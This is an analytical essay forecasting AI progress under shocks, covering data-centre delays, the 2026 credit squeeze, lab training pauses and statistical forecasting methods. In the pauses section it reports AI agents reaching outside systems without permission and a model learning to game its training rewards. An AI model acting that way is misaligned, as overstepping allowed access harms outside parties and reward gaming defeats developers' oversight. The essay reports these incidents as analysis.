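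AI models have had less impressive results in direct tests of AI research. In a test that METR published in 2026, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers had competed since 2024. Each model could spend up to $10,000 on computing and running costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of working time for each 1% gain. Newer models might do better, and the tested models started from a version that people had already improved 77 times, so few easy gains remained.

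Speeding up part of the work also has limited value if the rest stays slow. A comment on a post by METR's Kwa gives the example of a researcher who spends half their time coding. If everything else is a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding can at most double the researcher's output. Amdahl's law puts the same kind of limit on the speedup from adding processor cores.

In a variant of the compute model, Whitfill and colleagues added research labour to the second equation, giving it about two-thirds of the weight and compute one-third. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45%, instead of the original model's 50%. If AI models also count as labour and compute growth falls from 5x to 2.2x a year, total research labour would have to grow about 8x a year, with the same figures, to keep the horizon on its old path.

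Companies could not hire people at that rate, but they can run more copies of a model. Those copies use chips that are also needed for training and experiments. A compute slowdown would therefore also limit the number of copies available to do research, unless the compute needed to run each one fell fast enough to compensate. The Anthropic evidence does not show whether it would, because it comes from a period when the company's compute was still growing.

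## Data-centre plans, construction delays and the credit squeeze of 2026

Compute can only keep growing if companies build the data centres they have planned. In 2026 many sites fell behind schedule because they lacked power, equipment or permits, and from October investors became less willing to fund new ones.

### Spending plans and contracts

The AI industry's four largest builders tell investors every quarter how much capex they expect for the year, though the industry has no published programme like those of EU governments. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects their 2026 guidance in billions of dollars.

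| Company | Given in January | Given in July | Given in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. To meet their guidance, they need to spend $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely.

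A company can change its guidance every quarter, but contracts are harder to get out of. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. The total is more than five times its capex for 2026, although it also covers energy and inventory and is spread over several years. Meta has agreed to lease data centres in Texas and Louisiana from 2028 and 2029.

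Even a signed contract may not hold if the supplier fails to deliver. Anthropic has a $45 billion contract with Nscale, a British company planning a data centre in West Virginia. Anthropic could cancel if Nscale fails to raise the money or misses its delivery deadline, according to a Korean summary of Financial Times reporting (정, 2026, *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*).

### From announcement to usable capacity

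Developers have announced far more data-centre capacity than anyone expects them to build. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 241 GW of planned American data centres at the end of 2025, 159% more than at the start of the year, but only a third of the projects were under active development (Fortune, 2026). Developers often announce several sites at once and then see which gets power and permits first.

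A data centre passes through several stages before it adds to the compute that AI companies can use.

| Stage | What it means | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A developer has named a site and usually a date | The project may have no land, permits, power or customer |
| Financed | The owner or its lenders have committed the money | Costs may rise, or lenders may stop paying if the work falls behind |
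| Under construction | Builders are at work on the site | Equipment may arrive late, or electricians may be scarce |
| Powered | The grid or an on-site plant can supply the building | Cooling equipment or chips may be missing |
| Usable | Customers can run work on the chips | Equipment can still fail |

The order can vary, since some developers start building before they have all the money or power they need.

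A site in New Jersey, built for the cloud company Nebius, shows how long the later stages of construction can take. In March 2025 its developer promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The shell went up quickly, but the electrical and cooling systems took much longer. In mid-December the site had about 25 MW running, and it probably reached 50 MW in January or February. That was still fast for the industry, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

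Analysts can track much of this work with satellite images, which show data halls, substations and many kinds of cooling equipment, but not the chips inside. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in Tennessee and the United Arab Emirates with company announcements and found that the two did not always agree. Installed chips also need time before they can do useful work. Elon Musk put this delay at about two months for his company, according to Thoelcke's *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (2026).

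### Rival counts of late projects

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate predicted that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity due worldwide that year would be late. The firm tracks 777 sites larger than 50 MW that developers have announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due for completion in 2026. Sightline Climate (2026) reported that only about 5 GW of this was under construction and that the other 11 GW had not progressed beyond the announcement.

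Sightline also relied on the record of 2025, when, by its own account, 26% of the data-centre capacity due that year was late. Latitude Media (2026) instead reports the figure as 26% of 110 projects. The two measures would differ if small sites were late more often than large ones, and Sightline's analyst told Latitude Media that smaller and newer developers had the most delays. The firm had recorded only nine outright cancellations.

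The forecast doesn't quite fit the construction figures. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so hardly any project that had not started by February could open by December. That would make 11 of the 16 GW, or 69%, late. Sightline's range of 30–50% could be right only if some projects were built unusually fast or had already started without appearing in its data.

Even if half the capacity were late, 8 GW would still open on time, a third more than opened in 2025. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the 2025 total, nearly 6 GW, was a record and that Sightline expected 2026 to beat it. Capacity can therefore grow rapidly despite a high rate of delay if developers announce much more than they did the year before.

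In April, SynMax, which analyses satellite images, estimated that about 40% of US data-centre projects due in 2026 were at risk of being more than three months late. Its analysts looked for cleared land and foundations, then checked what they saw against permits, company statements and interviews.

One of the sites, in Shackelford County, Texas, is a ten-building campus for Oracle and OpenAI with a planned capacity of 1.4 GW, due in the second half of 2026. In early April, builders had cleared land for six buildings and started work on only one. SynMax thought this building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. A 1.2 GW site in Milam County also had one building under way. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) quotes OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy as saying that work was on schedule.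 None of them gave a completion date for a whole campus, so "on schedule" could refer only to a site's first building.

News reports turned Sightline's estimate into a claim that half of the American data centres due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis replied in June. They objected mainly that Sightline mostly counts large public announcements, many from inexperienced developers whose dates were never realistic. Their own satellite data showed that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. The comparison is fair only if that capacity is also due in 2026, because a large campus already under construction may not open until 2027 or later.

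Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had barely changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026. The forecast moved by about 1% for data centres that the largest cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent.

All these estimates could be roughly right. Suppose experienced builders plan 10 GW, of which 10% is late, and newcomers announce another 10 GW, of which 90% is late. An analyst who counts every announcement will find half the capacity late, while one who left out the newcomers from the start will find 10% late and will hardly need to change the forecast when the newcomers fall behind.

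The choice of sample therefore matters more than the percentage. Sightline's figure is a good reason to discount announcements heavily, but it is a weaker guide to what the largest companies will build. SynMax has direct evidence on individual sites, although 40% of projects may account for more or less than 40% of the capacity. SemiAnalysis probably has the best estimate of the total, but outsiders can't check it because the firm sells the data. A forecast that hardly changes can also be wrong. As evidence of their accuracy, Knuhtsen and colleagues cite a prediction that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. In June that prediction matched the company's own guidance, but the outcome was not yet known.

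SemiAnalysis identified serious delays. Oracle planned a campus in New Mexico with its own gas-fired power plants and told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. By then the state had refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators had opened a full review. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for the first power to 2029. 정 reports that in September Oracle warned others involved in the project that power might be late but kept its date.

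### What 2026 looks like so far

By mid-October 2026, a regulatory information company had found at least 47 large American projects that had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval that year, according to 정. The company did not count the projects that went ahead, so its figure can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Construction delays reduced Microsoft's capital spending before more expensive credit could have had much effect. The company spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the expected $50 billion. It blamed outside suppliers for delivering cloud capacity late and said its spending plans had not changed, according to the Taiwanese report *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (聯合新聞網, 2026).

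At least one of the largest sites, Colossus 2, did better. Around June, Epoch AI expected it to reach the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s by July, and it has since passed that level. On this evidence, individual sites were often delayed in 2026, but the industry as a whole may well have added a record amount of capacity.

### Credit from October to December

The financial trouble began with doubts about OpenAI's revenue. AI shares fell on 8 October after a report that it was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, 2026). OpenAI was on course for about $50 billion a year, $20 billion less than earlier estimates, according to ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (2026). The news mattered to data-centre builders because OpenAI is a major customer of companies that borrow heavily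 to supply it with compute.

"Neoclouds", young companies that rent out AI chips and buy most of them with borrowed money, were among the hardest hit. CoreWeave's shares fell 23.6% in the week to 16 October. Its bonds also fell, which raised their yield, the annual return a buyer earns at the current price if the company repays in full. Bonds CoreWeave had issued in June at 9.675% now yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

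Some companies could no longer count on selling shares. SB Energy, the developer in Milam County, and Firmus, an Australian company backed by Nvidia, postponed or suspended plans to list on the stock market.

In the last week of October the doubts spread to much larger companies. Alphabet's shares had their worst day on record, falling about 12% after it reported negative free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex). Ma (2026) reports in *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* that OpenAI cut the target for its funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and its expected valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for Meta to negative but kept its high AA- rating. Yet in the same week Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, so strong borrowers could still raise large sums.

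CoreWeave reported higher revenue and raised its guidance on 10 November, and its shares rose by almost 25% the next day. By 20 November they had lost the whole gain. By 25 November CoreWeave's 2031 bonds yielded almost 18%, and the cost of insuring against default had reached record highs for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Anthropic, which had listed only days earlier, traded well below its offer price.

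Doubts about AI were only part of the cause. American inflation had reached 3.8%, and investors expected the central bank to raise interest rates in December. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections made tougher rules on data centres more likely. Nvidia had also removed and then rehired its chief executive. On 4 December, AI shares fell around the world again. OpenAI's annualised revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below its internal target, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*.

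### Evidence that the building plans held

None of the four largest builders cut its plans in response to the October falls. Their combined guidance fell by at most $5 billion between July and October, because Microsoft's suppliers were late. CoreWeave's chief executive said the company was "largely sold out through 2027". Thoelcke reports that rents for CoreWeave's older Nvidia chips rose by 30–50% in a quarter, although chips normally lose value as newer ones replace them. Before the squeeze, Oracle had renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher.

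These figures are good evidence that demand did not collapse before October. But CoreWeave needs lenders to believe that demand is strong, and the rents cover a quarter that ended before the squeeze began. Construction delays can also raise the rent on old chips by making new ones scarce, so high rents show that customers want more compute than they can get, but not that suppliers are building on time.

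CoreWeave's $132.5 billion order backlog depends on its customers' ability to pay. It includes large commitments from OpenAI, whose revenue has stalled. OpenAI can probably keep paying for some time, since it reports more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

Steady capex doesn't guarantee a steady supply of compute either. Barclays analysts thought shortages had raised the price of components such as memory. If so, part of the increase in capex guidance since January reflects higher prices, and the same budget now buys less compute.

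### Who depends on credit

CoreWeave depends heavily on outside money. In the third quarter, it spent $14.5 billion on new capacity, while its operations brought in only about $2 billion of cash. At the end of September, it had just over $4 billion on hand and $10.6 billion of debt due within a year, according to the German-language article *CoreWeave-Aktie*. *CoreWeave Aktie* reports that the company's net interest for the quarter was $846 million, four times its operating profit.

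But neoclouds account for a small part of total planned spending. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) compares the yearly capex plans of eight companies, which total about $973 billion, although Oracle's figure covers a different financial year. CoreWeave and Nebius plan to spend $65 billion between them, or about 7%. Oracle, which also relies heavily on debt, plans to spend another $92.5 billion. If these three companies halved their planned spending, the total would fall by about 8%.

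Bond yields show a similar divide. On 1 December CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded 16.2%, compared with 8.7% for an Oracle bond and 5.5% for one from Amazon, according to market data in *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*. The extra yield over government bonds had risen in three months by 1.78 percentage points for Oracle, but by only 0.15 points for four large competitors.

The largest companies are less exposed, but they no longer pay for everything from their own cash. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $62 billion over the past year, down from $209 billion a year earlier. S&P expects Meta's free cash flow to be negative until at least 2028. J.P. Morgan's asset managers estimated in August that the largest cloud companies would invest $5.5 trillion in AI by 2030, with only about a quarter coming from cash flow and new shares. If credit became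 expensive for these companies too, the effect on compute would be many times larger than if a few neoclouds failed.

### How dearer credit reaches installed compute

Higher interest alone may not stop a profitable project. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to buy chips and repays the loan in equal yearly instalments over five years. At 7% interest it pays $244 million a year, and at 16% it pays $305 million, a quarter more. If the rent it charges for the chips rises by 30%, the extra income can cover the higher payments. The greater danger is that lenders refuse a new loan, or that a company can't refinance an old one.

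Lenders have mostly become more selective about collateral. In early December, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding 16–18%, but it found strong demand for a $4.35 billion loan at about 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate. The loan is secured on chips that serve a contract with Meta, so the lenders rely mainly on Meta to pay, according to a later article also titled *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*.

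Wheatley (2026) reports in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that CoreWeave also expects to get most of the money it needs in 2027 from customers' advance payments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. A neocloud with a strong customer can therefore keep building, but it becomes even more dependent on that customer. A developer without such a customer may have to stop before construction starts.

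That lost construction will not affect installed compute for some time. Data centres usually take 12 to 18 months to build, so a project that would have started in October 2026 would have opened between October 2027 and April 2028, and its chips would have been usable about two months later. After 1973, American utilities likewise finished many reactors that were well advanced and cancelled those they had barely started.

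The lag can be much shorter when a company runs out of money for chips. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, and buildings made up the rest. If a company has an almost finished building but can't buy the chips, the loss of compute shows up within months. Existing orders limit this effect, because equipment makers often have queues of several years. If a neocloud fails, the next customer can take its place in the queue, and the failure then affects who owns the compute more than the total amount.

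### Delay or slope change

Nobody yet knows whether the squeeze will only delay the build-out or cause a lasting slowdown in its growth. The difference is large, even over three years. The capacity of newly sold AI chips has recently grown about 2.5x a year. Capex grew 84% in the year to the third quarter. At that rate, more capacity per dollar accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.36. The table applies that rough split to other rates of capex growth.

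| Path of capex | Growth of new chip capacity per year | New capacity after three years, compared with 2.5x growth |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 84% a year | 2.5x | 100% |
| Grows 84% a year, after a six-month delay | 2.5x | 63% |
| Grows 37% a year | 1.9x | 41% |
| Stays flat | 1.4x | 16% |

The third row is the growth in capex that would take the four largest companies from about $730 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027. Sustained growth at this rate would reduce new capacity by more than a six-month delay would, even though spending would still be rising quickly. The split is approximate because capex also pays for buildings and for Amazon's warehouses, and component prices have been changing.

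Some investors already expect something close to the last row. Thoelcke quotes a passing guess from Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower, who suggested in November that spending on data centres up to 2030 might be $3–4 trillion instead of $7 trillion. Over four years that is $0.75–1 trillion a year, hardly more than in 2026. This would be a slope change, and in the model from the previous section it would slow the growth of AI task horizons roughly in proportion.

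Spending would probably slow even without a squeeze. S&P expects Meta's capex to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027, but only to $252 billion in 2028, and then to level off. Oracle expects its own capex to fall in the financial year that begins in mid-2028. Epoch AI also argues that longer planning and construction times will slow compute growth, because companies prefer to expand in steps and decide after each one whether to continue. A forecaster who attributes every later slowdown to the events of October 2026 will therefore overestimate the effect of the shock.

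The earliest useful evidence will be capex guidance for 2027, new construction starts, and orders for chips and electrical equipment. If these hold up while opening dates slip by a few months, the squeeze has probably delayed projects. If companies start fewer projects each quarter, even where power and permits are available, growth itself has slowed. As a baseline for 2027, Enterprise DNA reports 6.3 GW under construction out of 21.5 GW announced. These figures seem to come from Sightline's count and share its weaknesses.

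Opening dates will provide firmer evidence, but it will take longer to arrive. According to Epoch AI's table, Google's Goodnight site should reach the capacity of 2 million H100s in October 2027, a site in Cedar Rapids should reach 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million in January 2028. If all three open about six months late and the sites after them keep the same spacing, the industry has been delayed. If each new site is further behind schedule than the one before, or companies shelve the next group altogether, the slope of the trend has changed. Builders had started many of these sites before October 2026, so openings from 2028 onwards will be the best test of the squeeze's effect.

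## The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted part of their work while they improved security, after AI agents under test had reached outside computer systems without permission. The companies held back training for which they already had the chips, whereas expensive credit can keep companies from buying chips.

### What stopped and for how long

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026). The company restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path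 to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments (sets of tasks with their scoring rules) for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most RL, but some environments still needed manual review, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI's next pause, in September, also stopped the company's own use of its frontier models. It ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

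The longest delay, which did not follow an incident, was at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

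Anthropic had also interrupted its work earlier in the year, before the summer's incidents became known. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of the environments. Past trends in AI progress presumably include some interruptions like these, so a forecaster should count only unusually long or frequent ones as shocks.

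### Looking for the pauses in the capability trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models without reasoning training. An estimate for all frontier models since April 2024 is about 15 points a year.

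At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress comes to about half a point, which is too small for the index to measure. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 in an earlier edition and at 153.06 in September 2026. The model was the same, but its score fell by the equivalent of more than three weeks of frontier progress.

Epoch AI also calculates a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model. On 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the trend was 165.3 and the interval ran from 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI's summer pause had stopped some of Astra's training. Even if the pause set Astra back by two weeks, it lowered the model's score by only half a point. The interval was almost nine points wide, so no one could have detected the pause from any plausible score.

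The next table shows how far the frontier would fall behind if all progress stopped, which none of the real pauses came close to.

| Length of a complete halt | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI's September pause) | 0.4 |
| 2 weeks (OpenAI's summer pause) | 0.5 |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic's delay) | 1.6 |
| 3 months | 3.5 |
| 7.5 months | 8.8 |

The bottom of the prediction interval is 3.3 points below the trend in September 2026 and 3.6 points below it in December. A complete halt of about three months would lower the expected score by about that much, so the next record-setting model would have roughly an even chance of scoring below the interval. A halt would have to last about seven and a half months to move the whole interval below its old lower edge and make a single model nearly certain to score below that edge. Several models together could reveal a shorter halt, but only after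 companies had released them.

A halt at one company would be harder still to detect. In Epoch AI's September data, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.8 points apart, or about three weeks of progress. If either company had stopped, the other could soon have set the next record. METR's time horizons would not make a halt easier to detect, since at a doubling time of four months they grow by only about 8% in two weeks.

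The index can also appear to show a pause where none happened, because the record stays flat between releases while the trend line keeps rising. In November 2025, just before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the record was 3.6 points below the trend. At the end of August 2026, the record was still the 162.5 points that Claude Fable 5 had scored in June. That was 2.5 points below the trend, a smaller gap than in November, but an analyst who knew about the pauses might have blamed them for it.

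### Late releases, late training and slower growth

Epoch AI dates each score by the model's release, so a company can make progress look slower by holding back a finished model. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. A model exactly on trend in February would be 4.7 points below trend if released in June, and probably outside the prediction interval. A delayed release can therefore be easier to see in the index than any of the training pauses, even if training never slowed.

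The company can use an unreleased model for its own research, so holding back a release doesn't necessarily delay later models. This advantage shrinks if the company also restricts internal use. Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

A delay to training postpones the model, but researchers can recover some of the time. In mid-August, around the time of the RL pause, OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since January 2025, Fortune (2026) reported, though this count doesn't measure how large or useful the experiments were. In the compute model of Whitfill and colleagues, experiments improve the algorithms, so a postponed training run should start with better methods. Amodei expects Anthropic's smaller-scale research to make up for part of its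 six-week delay but by no means all, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

In September, Amodei called for a much larger change, an "extra year or two". If the whole industry stopped for a year and then resumed at its old pace, the trend would be delayed by a year. If it instead took four years to make three years' worth of progress, the index would rise 10.5 points a year rather than 14, or 8.4 if it took five. Amodei opposes stopping development, so his proposal is closer to a change in slope than a delay.

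Short waits can also change the slope if companies repeat them. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company produced such a model every three months and every wait added its full length to the cycle, a 14-day wait would slow progress by about 13%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 40–50%. The real effect should be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

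Moving staff could have a similar lasting effect. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. If they stay in those roles, capability research will have fewer people even after pre-training resumes.

A lasting slowdown looks like a long halt at first. If growth fell from 14 to 7 points a year, the index would be 3.5 points below its old trend after six months, the same as after a complete three-month halt. A year later, the gap would be 10.5 points with the slowdown but still 3.5 with the halt.

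### Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published timelines in August 2026 on the condition that AI progress continues "as fast as technically feasible". In the IMF paper's terms this is a projection, with full speed as the assumed policy. To turn it into a forecast of when some capability will arrive, one also needs the chance of a deliberate slowdown and the likely arrival date if one happens:

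P(by 2030) = P(by 2030 | full speed) × P(full speed) + P(by 2030 | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if development continues at full speed and a 20% chance if it slows down, and gives a slowdown a 30% chance. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 48%. The August timelines give only the full-speed probability, which is 60% in this example. Someone who considered a slowdown almost certain could accept that figure and still expect the capability to arrive after 2030.

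A long pause therefore couldn't prove such a projection wrong, because the projection's condition would no longer hold. Strictly speaking, the condition had already failed in August, when OpenAI held back training it could have run. A delay of a few weeks hardly changes a date several years away, so the timelines remained useful, but nobody could check them directly after a year-long halt.

The group's own recommendations show how much the condition can differ from a prediction. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post on the group's blog, Lifland (2026) writes that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

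### Whether longer pauses are likely

The main argument against long pauses is competition. A laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims, according to a report summarised by Fudan University. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He also said that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back.

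Investors add to this pressure, especially now that credit is tighter. Anthropic's wait was 14 days, while Amodei recommended 60 to 90, and UNN attributes the gap to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. Anthropic also kept selling new products during the month it had originally planned to start pre-training, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors didn't mind.

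Incidents are the main reason to expect more pauses. OpenAI paused training twice in three months, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's safety framework also requires it to slow the development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it has the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). More capable models could cause more serious incidents, and problems that are harder to fix would need longer pauses. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if security and alignment have not improved enough by January.

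OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, more than a quarter of a three-month period. If short pauses kept taking up that share of the time, and all progress stopped during each one, growth in the index would fall from 14 to about 10 points a year.

The events of 2026 suggest that incidents affect how often companies pause and that competition limits how long they stop. More pauses of a few weeks therefore seem likely, but a halt of many months would probably need a law or an agreement that also bound competitors. Support for coordination has grown. In August Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the frontier companies had together signed a letter on pacing, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Lifland thinks even a slowdown by all American companies would be too short without international agreement, because he believes it would need to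 last years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

Competitors would also need to know that the others had really stopped. Anthropic disclosed its pre-training delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But as techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts.

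## How a forecaster can allow for sudden breaks

No forecaster in 1972 could have known the date of the oil embargo, but forecasters can prepare for a break. Before one happens, they can publish a wide enough range of outcomes and a separate probability for a break. Afterwards, they can correct the forecast quickly instead of waiting for the old trend to return.

### Why a fitted model keeps missing in the same direction

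A forecast failure is an error much larger than a model's past record would suggest. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry traced most of these failures to location shifts, which are changes in the average level or average growth rate of a series. A location shift can ruin the forecasts of even a model that described the past perfectly. Other faults in a model usually do less harm. For example, leaving out a relevant variable makes forecasts less precise, but the average error stays at zero as long as the average of that variable doesn't change.

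Take an invented index that gains 10 points a year on average. After an unusual year, the gain returns halfway to the average, so a gain of 14 points typically leads to one of 12. A forecaster has estimated this pattern correctly and predicts

next gain = 10 + 0.5 × (latest gain − 10)

The average then falls from 10 to 2. The gain now moves halfway towards 2 each year, but the forecaster keeps using the old formula. The table shows the forecasts, with their errors in brackets.

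| Year after the shift | Actual gain | Fitted model | Model with intercept correction | Latest gain repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 (−4) | 10 (−4) | 10 (−4) |
| 2 | 4 | 8 (−4) | 4 (0) | 6 (−2) |
| 3 | 3 | 7 (−4) | 3 (0) | 4 (−1) |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 (−4) | 2.5 (0) | 3 (−0.5) |

The fitted model is 4 points too high every year because it always predicts a recovery towards 10. In year 3 it predicts that the gain will rise from 4 to 7, but the gain falls to 3. Hendry (2005) describes the same problem in standard economic models, whose forecasts after such a shift tend to move in the opposite direction to the data. Re-estimating the model each year helps only slowly, because the new data are at first a small part of the record. American utilities had this problem when forecasting electricity demand after 1973.

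An intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. In year 2 the model predicts 8, its last error was −4, and the corrected forecast is 4. Written out, the correction turns the formula into

next gain = latest gain + 0.5 × (latest gain − previous gain)

The old average of 10 has cancelled out. Economists call this differencing because the formula now uses only the latest gain and its change from the year before. Repeating the latest gain is even simpler, but it removes the error more gradually in this example.

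Both methods are less accurate than the fitted model in calm years. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of σ points affects each year's gain. Without a shift, the fitted model's typical error is σ. The corrected model's is 1.41σ, since it carries last year's noise into this year's forecast, and repeating the latest gain gives 1.15σ. After the shift, the fitted model's typical error is √(4² + σ²), so the intercept correction improves accuracy if σ is below 4. In general, it helps when the lasting error from the shift is larger than the ordinary noise. Hendry likewise found that extra differencing reduces bias but somewhat increases variance.

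Clements, Hendry and a colleague tested forecasting models on British data. Ordinary models made large errors in forecasting GDP growth between 2008 and mid-2011, while corrected or differenced versions of the same models avoided significant failure. Unemployment had no comparable shift between 2009 and 2014, and the corrections did not improve forecasts of it.

These forecasts looked only one quarter or one year ahead. Hendry's *Seeing into the Future* presents such devices as a way to avoid systematic failure after a location shift. They cannot correct for a shift that comes after the forecast is made, so they improve a four-year projection only when the forecaster updates it.

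Noise in the latest growth rate also causes larger errors over a longer horizon. Suppose yearly growth in compute typically differs from its average by a factor of 1.5. A forecaster who extends last year's growth for four years compounds that error to a factor of about 5. Using the average of the last four years reduces the error to a factor of about 2.3, but the forecast then takes longer to reflect a real change in slope.

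### Ranges built from past errors

Analysts often base prediction intervals on how closely a model fits the data used to build it, but these intervals tend to be too narrow. Errors in real forecasts are a better basis because they also reflect wrong models, revised data and any shocks that occurred.

The US Federal Reserve uses a method of this kind, which the economists David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip documented. They take the errors that government and private forecasters made over the past twenty years and calculate the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) at each horizon. The range extends one such error either side of the current projection. If future errors resemble past ones and are centred on zero, about 70% of outcomes should fall inside it. For the sample of 306 IMF programmes, the same method would give a range of about four percentage points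 either side of projected growth, but the forecaster should first lower the centre by the average shortfall.

Such a range depends on what happened during the chosen period. The Federal Reserve's estimates of uncertainty about growth rose considerably once the record included the financial crisis. A forecaster in 2007 who used only the calm years before the crisis would have published a range that was much too narrow.

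Most technologies have no archive of old forecasts, so Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made forecasts afterwards, using only data that would have existed at the time. They used yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. For each technology and each past year, they fitted a simple model to the preceding few years and compared its forecasts with the actual costs in later years.

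Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. A shock in this model has a permanent effect. If a factory fire raises the cost by 20%, later progress starts from the higher cost, whereas a fitted trend line would predict a return to the old path. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift. Its error has two parts:

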